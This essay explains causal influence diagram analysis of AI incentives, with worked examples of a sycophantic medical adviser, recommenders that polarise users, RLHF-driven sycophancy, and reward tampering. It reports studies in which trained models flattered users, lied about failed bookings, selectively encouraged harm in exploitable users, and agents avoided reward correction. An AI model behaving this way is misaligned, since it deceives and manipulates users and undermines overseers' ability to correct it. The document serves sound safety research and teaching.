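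This test is the simplest to apply. The diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if the variable lies on a path that follows the arrows from the decision to a utility node. Without such a path, the decision either can't affect the variable or can't affect utility through it. To prove that such a path is sufficient, the thesis version uses a model in which each variable on the path copies the one before it and everything else is set to zero, so the agent can gain utility only by acting through that path.

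The outcome has a control incentive even though the best policy sacrifices it, because the adviser would gain from a good outcome if it could have one without disappointing the patient. It can't, since it makes only one recommendation, and the incentive to reassure is stronger. Control incentives show the routes by which a decision affects the rating, but not which route determines the advice.

Carey discusses a finer test, based on intent. The test is whether the honest policy would do at least as well as the favourite-pleasing one if it were guaranteed the same reassurance. In our example it would, with an average rating of 1 against 0.85. If it were instead guaranteed only the same outcomes as the favourite-pleasing policy, it would average 0.5. By this test, the reason to please the patient rather than be honest is the effect on reassurance, not the effect on the outcome. This is more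 informative for finding a conflict of interest than a list of every variable the adviser could gain by influencing. But the test requires the numbers, since with the diagram alone, the results for intent are the same as those for instrumental control incentives.

### The same diagram, the opposite advice

Now suppose the company changes the rating form to give the outcome most of the weight, so that $U = 0.3C + 0.7Y$. The diagram's arrows stay the same. When the favourite and the better option differ, recommending the better option now earns 0.7 and recommending the favourite earns 0.3. The optimal policy is therefore always honest, and its expected rating is again 0.85.

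The table compares the two versions, leaving out the rating itself.

| Incentive | Diagram admits it for | Present with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Present with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | $F$, $T$ | $F$ (0.20) | $T$ (0.14) |
| Response incentive | $F$, $T$ | $F$ | $T$ |
| Value of control | $F$, $T$, $C$, $Y$ | $F$ (0.09), $C$ (0.15), $Y$ (0.15) | $F$ (0.09), $C$ (0.15), $Y$ (0.15) |
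| Instrumental control incentive | $C$, $Y$ | $C$, $Y$ | $C$, $Y$ |

The two rows about control are the same for the honest adviser and the flatterer, so we can tell them apart only by the rows about information and response, and we need the weights to do that.

The optimal policy always recommends the better option when the weight on reassurance is below one half, and always recommends the favourite when the weight is above one half. At exactly one half, neither fact has a response incentive, because one optimal policy ignores $F$ and another ignores $T$. A company could therefore reverse its model's advice with a small change to the objective that would not appear in the diagram.

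Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their results depend only on the causal structure. They therefore hold even when nobody knows how strongly one variable affects another, but they can't be used to compare the strength of incentives. A patient who knows about a human expert's stake can at least tell which way it pushes the advice. The diagram of our adviser contains one route to the rating that serves the patient and one that need not, and it doesn't show which will influence the adviser more.

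Carey says that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the diagram admits one, and suggests that a result like the one for d-separation might be possible. Variables that are not d-separated in a diagram are dependent in almost every model with that diagram. Our example suggests that response incentives are different. $T$ has no response incentive at any weight on reassurance above one half, which is half of the possible weightings, so the absence does not depend on a numerical coincidence.

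### What removing an arrow rules out

The tests are more useful for checking a redesign, because a negative result is conclusive. One obvious change is to hide the patient's favourite from the adviser. There is then no path from $F$ to $D$, so the advice can't respond to the favourite, whatever the weights are. With the original weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the adviser maximises its expected reward, at 0.65, by recommending the better option. Its advice becomes honest, although its reward still favours reassurance.

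One weakness of this protection is that observing $F$ is still worth 0.20 to the adviser, so anything that reveals the favourite brings the problem back. Everitt and colleagues warn that a predictor can similarly infer race, even when it is hidden, from correlations that nobody anticipated.

Another weakness is that an adviser can please patients without knowing what each of them wants. Suppose 80% of patients favour the operation. For a patient who would be better off with exercises, recommending exercises earns an expected $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.44$, and recommending the operation earns $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$. The optimal policy therefore recommends the operation to everyone and is right for one patient in five. No variable has a response incentive, because the advice never changes. With these weights, this happens when more than about 71% of patients favour the same option and it isn't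 the better one.

The company could instead remove the arrow from reassurance to the rating and set $U = Y$. The favourite can then affect the rating only through the recommendation, so d-separation shows that the link $F \to D$ is useless, and the minimal reduction drops it. Whatever the numbers, $F$ has no value of information, no response incentive and no value of control, and $C$ has no instrumental control incentive. The optimal policy recommends the better option, however many patients favour the operation.

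Patients may still be unhappy, because half of them will hear a recommendation they didn't want. Instrumental control incentives don't cover side effects like this. Carey adds a separate concept for them, the impact incentive, which is present when every optimal policy makes a variable differ from what it would have been under some baseline policy. If the baseline is the old policy of always recommending the favourite, honest advice reduces the share of patients who are reassured from 100% to 50%. We would accept that side effect here, but in other cases the side effect could be what we were worried about.

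Rating only the outcome also requires a grader who can observe the outcome, perhaps months after the conversation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to study cases where no grader can. In its main example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind, and its developers have the same report. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers can't check an answer about it, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the training objective. The system may still be able to infer from the other measurements whether the sun was out.

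Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee that a system will report its honest beliefs on questions its graders can't check, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The system could learn to report what it believes, or it could learn to predict which answer the graders would accept. As long as the graders are right, both policies give the same answers and receive the same reward, so a training method that depends only on behaviour can't favour one over the other. The policies diverge later, on questions where the graders would be mistaken.

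An adviser whose answers always satisfied a panel of surgeons might have learned to report the better treatment, or to report what surgeons tend to believe. Our patient would notice no difference until surgeons were wrong about something. Neither policy flatters anyone, so this problem is different from a rating that rewards reassurance, and removing the conflict of interest doesn't solve it.

### Why the arrows have to be causal

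These conclusions depend on drawing the right diagram. Two diagrams can give the same probabilities under every policy but imply different incentives, as Everitt and colleagues show with small examples in an appendix. The same can happen with the adviser. Reassurance depends only on the recommendation and the favourite, so we could write the rating directly in terms of $D$, $F$ and $Y$. We would then draw arrows from $D$ and $F$ straight to $U$, and none from $C$ to $U$. The predicted ratings would be the same, but there would no longer be a control incentive on reassurance.

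To choose between the diagrams, we have to ask what would happen to the rating if, say, a friend reassured the patient while the advice stayed the same. If the rating would go up, reassurance affects the rating and the original diagram is right. We might never learn this from records of past conversations, because in them reassurance always goes along with advice that matched the favourite.

The direction of an arrow matters too. If the patient's favourite shapes the wording of the message, the arrow runs from the favourite to the message, and the advice can respond to the favourite. A diagram with that arrow reversed could match the same statistics but would have no path from the favourite to the advice. The exception is value of information, whose test doesn't need causal arrows because it concerns only what one variable reveals about another.

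Everitt and colleagues list the need to know the causal structure as a limitation, but they consider it less serious here than in most uses of causal models, because many of the arrows follow from how developers design the system and its objective. The company in our example knows from its own design what the adviser can see and that the rating serves as the reward, but it would have to find out whether patients give higher ratings when they are reassured. Everitt and colleagues add that causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in a fixed diagram.

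Even when the facts are settled, analysts have some choice about what to count as the decision and the utility. Carey's example is a Q-learner, a program that estimates how much reward each action will lead to and picks the action with the highest estimate. If we treat the reward as its utility, the future state of its surroundings lies on the path to the reward, and the test finds a possible control incentive on that state. If we treat the program's own estimate as its utility, the state is no longer on the path, and the test doesn't find that incentive. The program would do the same harm in both cases, so a company would have some room to choose a diagram that makes its adviser look safer.

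### How the terms changed

Older papers use different names for these incentives. Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where people used them to make better decisions. Ronald Howard defined value of information in 1966, and Ross Shachter described value of control in 1986. Everitt and colleagues instead used the diagrams to predict what a system will do if training has optimised it for an objective.

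In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues called positive value of information an "observation incentive" and positive value of control an "intervention incentive". Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that these names were too strong, because an agent can have either incentive without it explaining anything the agent does. A chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, although it cannot bring that about. A pilot would have an observation incentive on the plane's altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair.

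Carey and colleagues therefore introduced two concepts that take account of what the agent can do, the "control incentive" and the "response incentive". The 2021 paper changed "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" and went back to the decision analysts' names for the two older concepts. In our example, the adviser would have an "intervention incentive" on the patient's favourite under the 2019 terms. That could easily alarm someone who thought it meant the adviser would try to change the patient's mind.

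### Other agents and longer conversations

The theorems cover one agent making one decision, which suits a single recommendation better than a consultation. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) proposes extending the analysis with causal games, in which several agents each have decisions and utilities of their own. This is harder than adding nodes, because other agents may adapt. In our example $C$ is a fixed function, but a patient who realised that the adviser always agreed might stop finding agreement reassuring. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that with several agents, more information can leave an agent worse off, since a rival who knows the agent has it may act more cautiously.

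According to Carey, single-agent tests can be wrong when other agents are present. They may fail to rule out an incentive that the other agents' strategies make impossible. They may also rule out an incentive that does arise, because one agent's policy can affect another's through routes the diagram leaves out. Carey leaves a full analysis to future work.

Researchers have made more progress with a single agent that makes several decisions. Carey's example is a combination lock with two digits, where the agent sets one digit at a time and scores only if both are right. The agent has an incentive to control the second digit only if the first is right, because otherwise the second can't affect its score. So an incentive at one decision can depend on the policy at another, and Carey defines different versions according to whether the incentive appears under all policies or only some, and whether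 those policies are optimal. An analyst can rule out every version at once by treating the other decisions as chance events and applying the single-decision test. Carey proves this for response incentives, instrumental control incentives and impact incentives.

In 2022, van Merwijk and colleagues published a complete test for value of information that covers several decisions. It applies when the agent forgets nothing that would still help it later. A model that rereads the whole conversation before each reply meets this condition within the conversation, but may not if the patient comes back a week later and the model has kept no record. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) goes further and defines models that repeat over time and can include how an agent forms its memories. Like the 2022 test, these models cover only one agent for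 now.

Suppose the company hides the favourite, keeps the original rating, and gives the adviser a second turn, so that it can ask one question before making a recommendation. Asking what the patient would prefer raises the best expected rating from 0.65 to 0.85, so the optimal policy is to ask and then recommend whatever the patient says. If the adviser's first message could also change the favourite, $F$ would lie on a path from a decision to the rating and could have an instrumental control incentive after all. An adviser that knew the better option could earn a rating of 1 by persuading each patient to prefer it and then recommending it, and with this objective the persuasion would benefit the patient.

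## When does a trained model gain by changing its user?

An AI adviser that talks to a patient before making its recommendation may earn a higher rating by changing what the patient wants. In the last example this helped the patient, because the outcome counted towards the rating. Other systems earn their reward from the user's behaviour alone. Most research on these systems has looked at recommenders, programs that choose which posts, videos or articles a person sees.

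### Opinions on the path to clicks

Everitt and colleagues describe a recommender that a company trains to maximise clicks. The company wants it to match posts to each user's interests. It doesn't want the recommender to use polarising posts to make users more predictable. The diagram has these arrows:

$$\text{original opinions} \to \text{model of opinions} \to \text{posts}$$

$$\text{posts} \to \text{influenced opinions} \to \text{clicks}$$

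Another arrow runs directly from posts to clicks, and one more runs from original opinions to influenced opinions. The choice of posts is the decision, and clicks are the utility.

The recommender chooses posts based only on its model of the user's opinions. Reading the posts may change those opinions, and the new opinions affect what the user clicks on. Influenced opinions therefore lie on a path from the decision to the utility, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on them. It doesn't admit one on the original opinions, because no post can change what the user thought before reading it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, in which case the recommender would gain by choosing posts that stir strong emotions.

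Some numbers show how large the gain could be. They follow a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, except for the size of the effect on opinions, which is made up. A left-leaning user will see 30 posts, and clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones. Showing only left-wing posts earns 12 clicks on average. Now suppose that every right-wing post hardens the user's views, and multiplies the chance of a click on later left-wing posts by 1.1, up to a maximum of 75%. Seven right-wing posts are enough to reach the maximum, so showing those first earns

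$$7 \times 0.1 + 23 \times 0.75 = 17.95$$

This is almost half as many clicks again, and the user ends up more partisan.

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. In our example, the prediction for a left-wing post stays at 40% whatever the user has read. Showing only left-wing posts still scores 12, but starting with seven right-wing posts now scores $7 \times 0.1 + 23 \times 0.4 = 9.9$. The recommender therefore no longer gains by provoking the user, though it still gains by showing posts the user likes.

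The repair fails if the predictions include the effect of earlier posts. This could easily happen, since a company would probably train its predictor on records of past clicks by people who had already read other posts. A predictor that used the user's reading history would forecast 75% after seven right-wing posts, and the model would again gain by provoking the user. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues suggest training the predictor to estimate how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

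### A recommender that learned to polarise

A diagram can't establish that an algorithm would discover such a strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this, and call the strategy user tampering.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram follows the recommender through many rounds. In each round, it sees a record of how the user responded to its recent recommendations, makes another, and earns a reward that depends on the response. They argue that this record leaves out the user's interests. Suppose Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a node for the user's hidden interests, which affect the next response. Earlier recommendations may have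 changed these interests, so the diagram has a path from a recommendation through the user's interests to later rewards.

In the simulation, the recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five kinds of user ranged from strongly left to strongly right, and partisans became more partisan when they saw posts from the other side. The recommender was a Q-learner, like the program in Carey's example. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple version because it provably converges on the optimal policy, while the larger versions used in industry may not.

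The policy it learned had three phases. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter showing centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the users' leanings. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. For the second half it went back to left-wing posts, which the users were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly showed centrists, whom the simulation made immune to polarisation, what they already liked. The same phases appeared with four kinds of user that were not in the training population.

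Tampering changed the recommendations greatly but added little to the reward. A crude policy that chose at random for the first ten posts, then kept using whichever source had done best, earned a similar total. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the harmful policy when a safer one would have done about as well. The result also suggests that a company could give up tampering without losing much reward, at least in this simulation.

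The polarising effect was an assumption, loosely based on studies in which people who saw opposing views on social media often became more polarised. The experiment is good evidence that an algorithm will exploit such an effect if it exists, but it doesn't measure how strong the effect is on a real platform.

### Why the usual remedies don't carry over

Researchers had proposed remedies for agents that interfere with their own reward process, and Kasirzadeh and Evans asked whether these would also stop user tampering. They concluded that most would not, because the two problems have different causal structures. An agent that tampers with its reward changes how outcomes are scored, as a recommender would if it altered its click counter. In user tampering, the counter stays accurate and the recommender changes the user, who then clicks more.

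Several of the remedies tie the agent's reward to a correct standard that its actions can't change, and they require that this standard not influence what the agent observes next. A user's interests can't meet that requirement, because they determine what the user clicks, and the recommender learns from the clicks. A company could meet it by deleting all records of the user's responses, but then the recommender would have nothing to learn from.

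They think the remedy that Everitt and colleagues proposed, which uses a separate model of the user's preferences, could carry over in principle, but they have practical doubts. The model would need to be very detailed, and it would go out of date. For example, someone who became interested in politics independently of the recommender would still see few political posts. If the company updated the model from the user's recent clicks, it would let the recommender's influence back in. To avoid this, it would have to separate the changes that the recommender caused from those that would have happened anyway.

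### Removing the gain but not the effect

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, build that separation into the objective. They call a variable delicate if it is hard to specify what it should be and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are their example. Let $Z$ be the delicate variable, $a$ the action that we want to score, and $\bar{a}$ a default action. Ordinary training scores the action by $U(a, Z_a)$, the reward when $Z$ responds to that action. A path-specific objective uses

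$$U(a, Z_{\bar{a}})$$

which is the reward the action would earn if $Z$ developed as it would have under the default. If the user would have become interested in politics anyway, this shows up in $Z_{\bar{a}}$, and the recommender gets credit for serving the new interest. It gets no credit for clicks that depend on a change it caused. The proposal of Everitt and colleagues is a special case in which $Z$ stays at its starting value.

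Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent going to get an ice cream. The long route earns 1, because the ice cream melts. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long route, because it is scored as if the person stays on the path. But if the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short route.

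Under this method, an agent can still affect the delicate variable as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on simulated recommenders whose users grew more interested in whatever they saw. It slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but some drift remained. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because users kept seeing the same topics. The method therefore makes an agent safe only if the variable is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues say that stability seems hard to prove, though one example can disprove it.

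Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't generally identify how much of an action's effect ran through a particular variable. To measure this, the company would need a good simulation of its users or further assumptions about them.

### From clicks to approval

Training language models on users' ratings creates a similar incentive. The best-known result is sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Sycophancy need not involve user tampering. The adviser that always recommended the patient's favourite treatment was sycophantic, but it couldn't change which treatment the patient preferred.

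That example assumed that patients give higher ratings when they are reassured, which a company would have to check. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a non-sycophantic one. People who talked to the sycophantic model rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. So a model that gets higher ratings by agreeing with people can also change them, even if the change itself doesn't raise its ratings.

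If raters prefer agreement, how much more sycophantic does training make a model? Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The grader is a reward model, which has learned to predict which of two answers people prefer, and training keeps the language model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the total to 1, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes. Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's false belief with probability $p$, and agreeing answers all score $\Delta$ more than correcting ones. After training, it agrees with probability

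$$\frac{p\,e^{\beta\Delta}}{p\,e^{\beta\Delta} + 1 - p}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $\beta\Delta = 1$, agreement rises from 30% to 54%. If answers that correct the user had the advantage instead, agreement would fall to 14%. A model that initially agreed 1% of the time would reach 2.7%, so the raters' bias increases agreement most when the model already gave both kinds of answer often.

Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in reward to biases in people's preferences. They also derive a correction that subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop sycophancy rising above its starting level. In their experiments, these differences were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration tested.

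### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined how far this could go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the model held conversations, the simulated users gave a thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained the model on the results. The conversations began from about 128,000 different prompts in four settings:

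- In therapy-like conversations, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, gave good ratings for encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- In a booking service, the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of it, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.
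- In conversations about a risky choice, such as whether to try smoking, users were undecided. If they went ahead they had a good experience at first, which raised their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
- When users asked about politics, the model learned to agree strongly with their views, however extreme.

The third setting is closest to user tampering, because the model earned its reward by changing what the user did. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also developed it.

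In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and gave them that encouragement, while behaving properly with everyone else. It did so even when the background did not describe them as gullible.

To prevent the harm, Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety data to the training, up to 75% of the total, but this made little difference. They also had another model discard conversations it judged harmful. This often helped, but in the booking service the trained model switched from lying about bookings to discouraging people from making them, which is harder to detect.

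Williams and colleagues simulated these users and designed the feedback so that harmful answers could win approval. They concede that the setting with risky choices is unrealistic. Their case depends only on at least a few real users rewarding harmful answers, which is easy to believe. Paid raters would be harder to exploit in this way, because a model usually has no information about the particular rater who will judge its answer. Training over conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to produce significantly more harm, so we can't learn much from the experiments about slow persuasion.

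### The GPT-4o update

In one real case, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. As well as flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT then had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

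A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. OpenAI combines several reward signals with different weights, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks, but isn't certain, that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This resembles our surgery example, in which the adviser went from honesty to flattery when the weight on reassurance passed one half. OpenAI doesn't give the weights of its reward signals, so we can't tell how large a change was needed.

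The tests before release mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well. A trial that measures approval is poorly suited to detecting a model that has become too good at winning approval. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and will let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the figures look good.

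### How much does approval explain?

Sycophancy is common in released models. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of cases where members of an online forum had agreed that the poster was in the wrong. But giving way to a user is not always a mistake. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of medical and mathematical questions in which models gave way in 58.2% of cases, but went from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%.

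We can't tell from such rates whether training on approval is responsible. Two studies from late 2026 examined this using open models whose developers publish versions from different stages of training. These models first learn to predict text, then to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and are later trained on preferences between answers.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, applied three sycophancy tests to three small model families. Before preference training, the fine-tuned models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. In one family, agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during a later stage that had no user to please and rewarded answers a program could verify.

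Approval may still have had an indirect effect. Larger models that had been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so the small models may have picked up the habit by imitation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They also found that the preferred answers in the preference data were somewhat more sycophantic than the rejected ones, as we would expect from the theory of Shapira and colleagues.

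Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain some of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. They tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. The first behaviour is moving towards a claim about the answer that comes with the question. Even models that had only learned to predict text did this, and a professor's claim moved them more than an unreliable stranger's. The second is giving up an answer already stated. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", those early models mostly kept their correct answers. Versions from supervised fine-tuning onwards gave theirs up more often. Preference training then reduced the problem in one family and made it worse in another.

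Yao and colleagues also warn against relying on how often a model changes its answer. A model switches only when the push from the user's claim is larger than the lead its original answer had. In log-odds, a push of 2 overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 3. Later training increases these leads, so a model may switch less often without giving the user's opinion any less weight.

An AI adviser may flatter its user even if a check finds no incentive to flatter in its training objective, because a model can also learn to flatter from its training examples.

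### Informing and manipulating

An incentive to influence someone is not always a fault in an adviser. A doctor who explains why an operation is unlikely to help will change the patient's mind, and ought to. In the surgery example, we have assumed so far that the patient always follows the advice. Suppose instead that the patient follows it only if convinced, and that the company rewards the adviser only for a good outcome, which removes the reason to flatter. The adviser still has a reason to persuade, because the patient's belief now lies on the path from the advice to the reward. The diagram therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on that belief.

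A path-specific objective would be the wrong remedy here, because the company would be scoring the adviser as though nothing it said could affect the patient's beliefs. The adviser would then gain nothing by explaining its advice.

Intention doesn't separate the two cases either, because an honest doctor and a swindler both intend to change the patient's mind. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome's variable lies on a path from the agent's decision to its utility, so both cases meet this condition.

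Kasirzadeh and Evans use a more demanding test, under which a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend in a world where its choices couldn't affect the user's later preferences. This works well for a news feed, where it distinguishes serving someone's tastes from shaping them. It would flag too much if we applied it to all the effects of advice. A doctor's ordinary explanations would fail the test, because a doctor whose words could never change a belief would have little reason to explain anything.

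Part of the difficulty is that Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. An adviser is there to improve the patient's beliefs about whether the operation works, but we might well want it to gain nothing by changing how much pain the patient would accept to avoid surgery. The framework of Farquhar and colleagues allows for this distinction because the designers decide which variables are delicate. Their recommender experiment protected users' preferences but not users' loyalty, on the assumption that there is nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. Someone has to make these judgments before drawing the diagram.

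When an adviser changes a user's beliefs, it helps to ask what the adviser's message depends on. An adviser that promises every patient a quick recovery gives no evidence about any patient's recovery. If a second adviser makes the same promise to 90% of the patients who will recover quickly and 20% of those who won't, hearing it should raise a patient's confidence in a quick recovery from 50% to 82%. Both advisers may change the patient's mind and gain by it, but only the second gives the patient any information. This test extends the idea of a response incentive from the adviser's recommendation to its explanation, a use that Everitt and colleagues don't discuss.

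It also covers statements that are true but misleading. The weather in New York may really have been bad when Williams and colleagues' booking model mentioned it. But the model had learned to raise doubts when a booking failed, so its question was little evidence of whether the trip was a good idea.

Testers can check for sycophancy without knowing the truth by changing the user. One test retells a personal conflict from the other party's point of view and checks whether the model sides with the narrator both times. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) considers this the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because the two judgments contradict each other. The plain objection that Yao and colleagues used works in a similar way. It includes no argument or alternative answer, so it gives a model little reason to abandon a high-confidence answer.

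Such tests can miss a model that targets only a few users. Williams and colleagues trained a model in a therapy setting where only 2% of users were exploitable, and it scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training. To catch it, a tester would have had to pose as one of the users it had learned to exploit.

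## When does a trained model gain by tampering with its own reward?

Suppose a hospital pays a surgeon a bonus that rises with her success rate. She can earn more by operating well, but also by accepting only easy cases. With enough influence, she could persuade the hospital to count every patient who goes home alive as a success, or alter the records it uses to calculate the rate. Any of these shortcuts would mislead a patient who relied on her track record, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence a novice can get. But only changing the definition and altering the records interfere with the assessment itself.

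An AI model trained by reinforcement learning can be in a similar position if its actions can affect the process that produces its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use causal influence diagrams in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) to work out when an agent would gain by interfering with that process, and which designs remove the gain. They don't discuss how people assess experts, so the comparison with the surgeon is only an analogy.

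### Changing the rule and faking the evidence

The reward a developer intends can differ from the reward the agent observes. A reward function, usually a computer program, calculates the observed reward from information about the world. The agent can tamper with this function by changing the program, its output or the feedback that developers use to update it. In an extreme case, a 1954 experiment let rats press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains, and they did so until they forgot to eat.

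The agent can also tamper with the reward function's input without changing the function, as the surgeon would by altering the records. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a fault in its GPS receiver. The fault lets the car appear to have arrived without going anywhere, so it stops driving.

Exploiting a badly written reward is different from tampering with it, and researchers often call it gaming. The surgeon who accepts only easy cases leaves the definition and the records as they are, and benefits because the hospital chose a poor measure. The AI adviser that always recommended the patient's favourite treatment was also gaming its reward, since patients actually were more satisfied and the company had chosen to reward satisfaction. The boundary is less clear for input tampering, which Everitt and colleagues also describe as a kind of gaming that works by feeding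 the reward function false information. Where the reward comes from people's feedback, user tampering can be a way of tampering with the reward.

An agent can tamper with its reward function without changing it. Developers often expect to correct a reward function as they go, and they assume that the agent won't avoid the correction. Everitt and colleagues count it as tampering if the agent violates any such assumption. We therefore can't identify tampering from the agent's actions unless we also know which part of its surroundings determines the reward and what the developers were assuming.

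### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step, it observes the reward

$$R = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times \text{diamonds in the goal area} + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times \text{rocks in the goal area}$$

The user wants diamonds and not rocks, so the intended settings are $\theta_{\text{diamond}} = 1$ and $\theta_{\text{rock}} = -1$. By mistake, the agent starts with these reversed. It can flip the sign of either setting by stepping on a particular square. Another square represents the user, and crossing it changes both settings to their intended values.

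To keep the sums short, suppose there is only one rock and one diamond. The table gives the reward per step for each result.

| In the goal area | Starting settings | Both settings at 1 | Intended settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock only | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Diamond only | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A standard agent maximises the reward it will observe, under whatever settings are in place at the time. The highest reward in the table is 2, so the agent sets both settings to 1 and collects both objects. Under the intended settings, this outcome is worth 0, the same as leaving the goal area empty.

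The diagram has two kinds of path from the agent's action to its later reward. One runs through the positions of the objects, which is how the developers want the agent to earn its reward. The other runs through the settings, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on them. The remedies are all meant to remove the path through the settings while keeping the path through the objects.

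### Using today's reward function to judge the future

Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested one remedy while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. The agent predicts what would happen under each plan, then scores the predictions with its current reward function, so later changes to the settings don't directly affect the score. Under the starting settings, a goal area containing both objects is worth 0, and changing the settings later can't make it worth 2.

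A path through the settings remains, however, because they will affect what the agent does later. An agent that plans for this can predict that if it crosses the user's square, it will later fetch the diamond, which is worth −1 by its present settings, whereas if nothing changes, it will fetch the rock, which is worth 1. It therefore avoids the user and the squares that change the settings, and gathers rocks. It has no incentive to improve its score by rewriting the reward function, but it does have an incentive to preserve it, even when it is wrong.

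This result needs three assumptions:

- The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.
- The reward function reveals nothing about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might change it to learn something from the user's reaction.
- The reward depends on the state of the world and not on what the settings happen to be at the time.

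Another version of the agent ignores future changes to the settings and chooses each action as though its present reward function would also guide all its later actions. This removes the remaining path, so the agent gains nothing by avoiding or seeking a correction. It sets off to fetch a rock and crosses the user's square on its direct route. Once its settings are corrected, it gathers diamonds as intended. This version doesn't need the second assumption, because it plans as if it would never see the later settings.

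Indifference has drawbacks too. The agent won't protect its reward function from an accident, and if the user had been standing out of the way, it would have kept gathering rocks. It may also undo its own work, such as filling the goal area with rocks and then removing them to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two versions depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function or to let the user change it. Developers may make this choice without noticing, because the common algorithm Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to the reward function, while some variants of SARSA, another algorithm, may plan for them.

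### Learning what the user wants

The agent that gathers diamonds accepts corrections but doesn't seek them. Direct learning gives it a reason to seek them, because its reward depends on what the user actually wants and it treats the user's corrections as evidence of that. The agent can't observe or change what the user wants, so the diagram has no path from its actions to its reward function.

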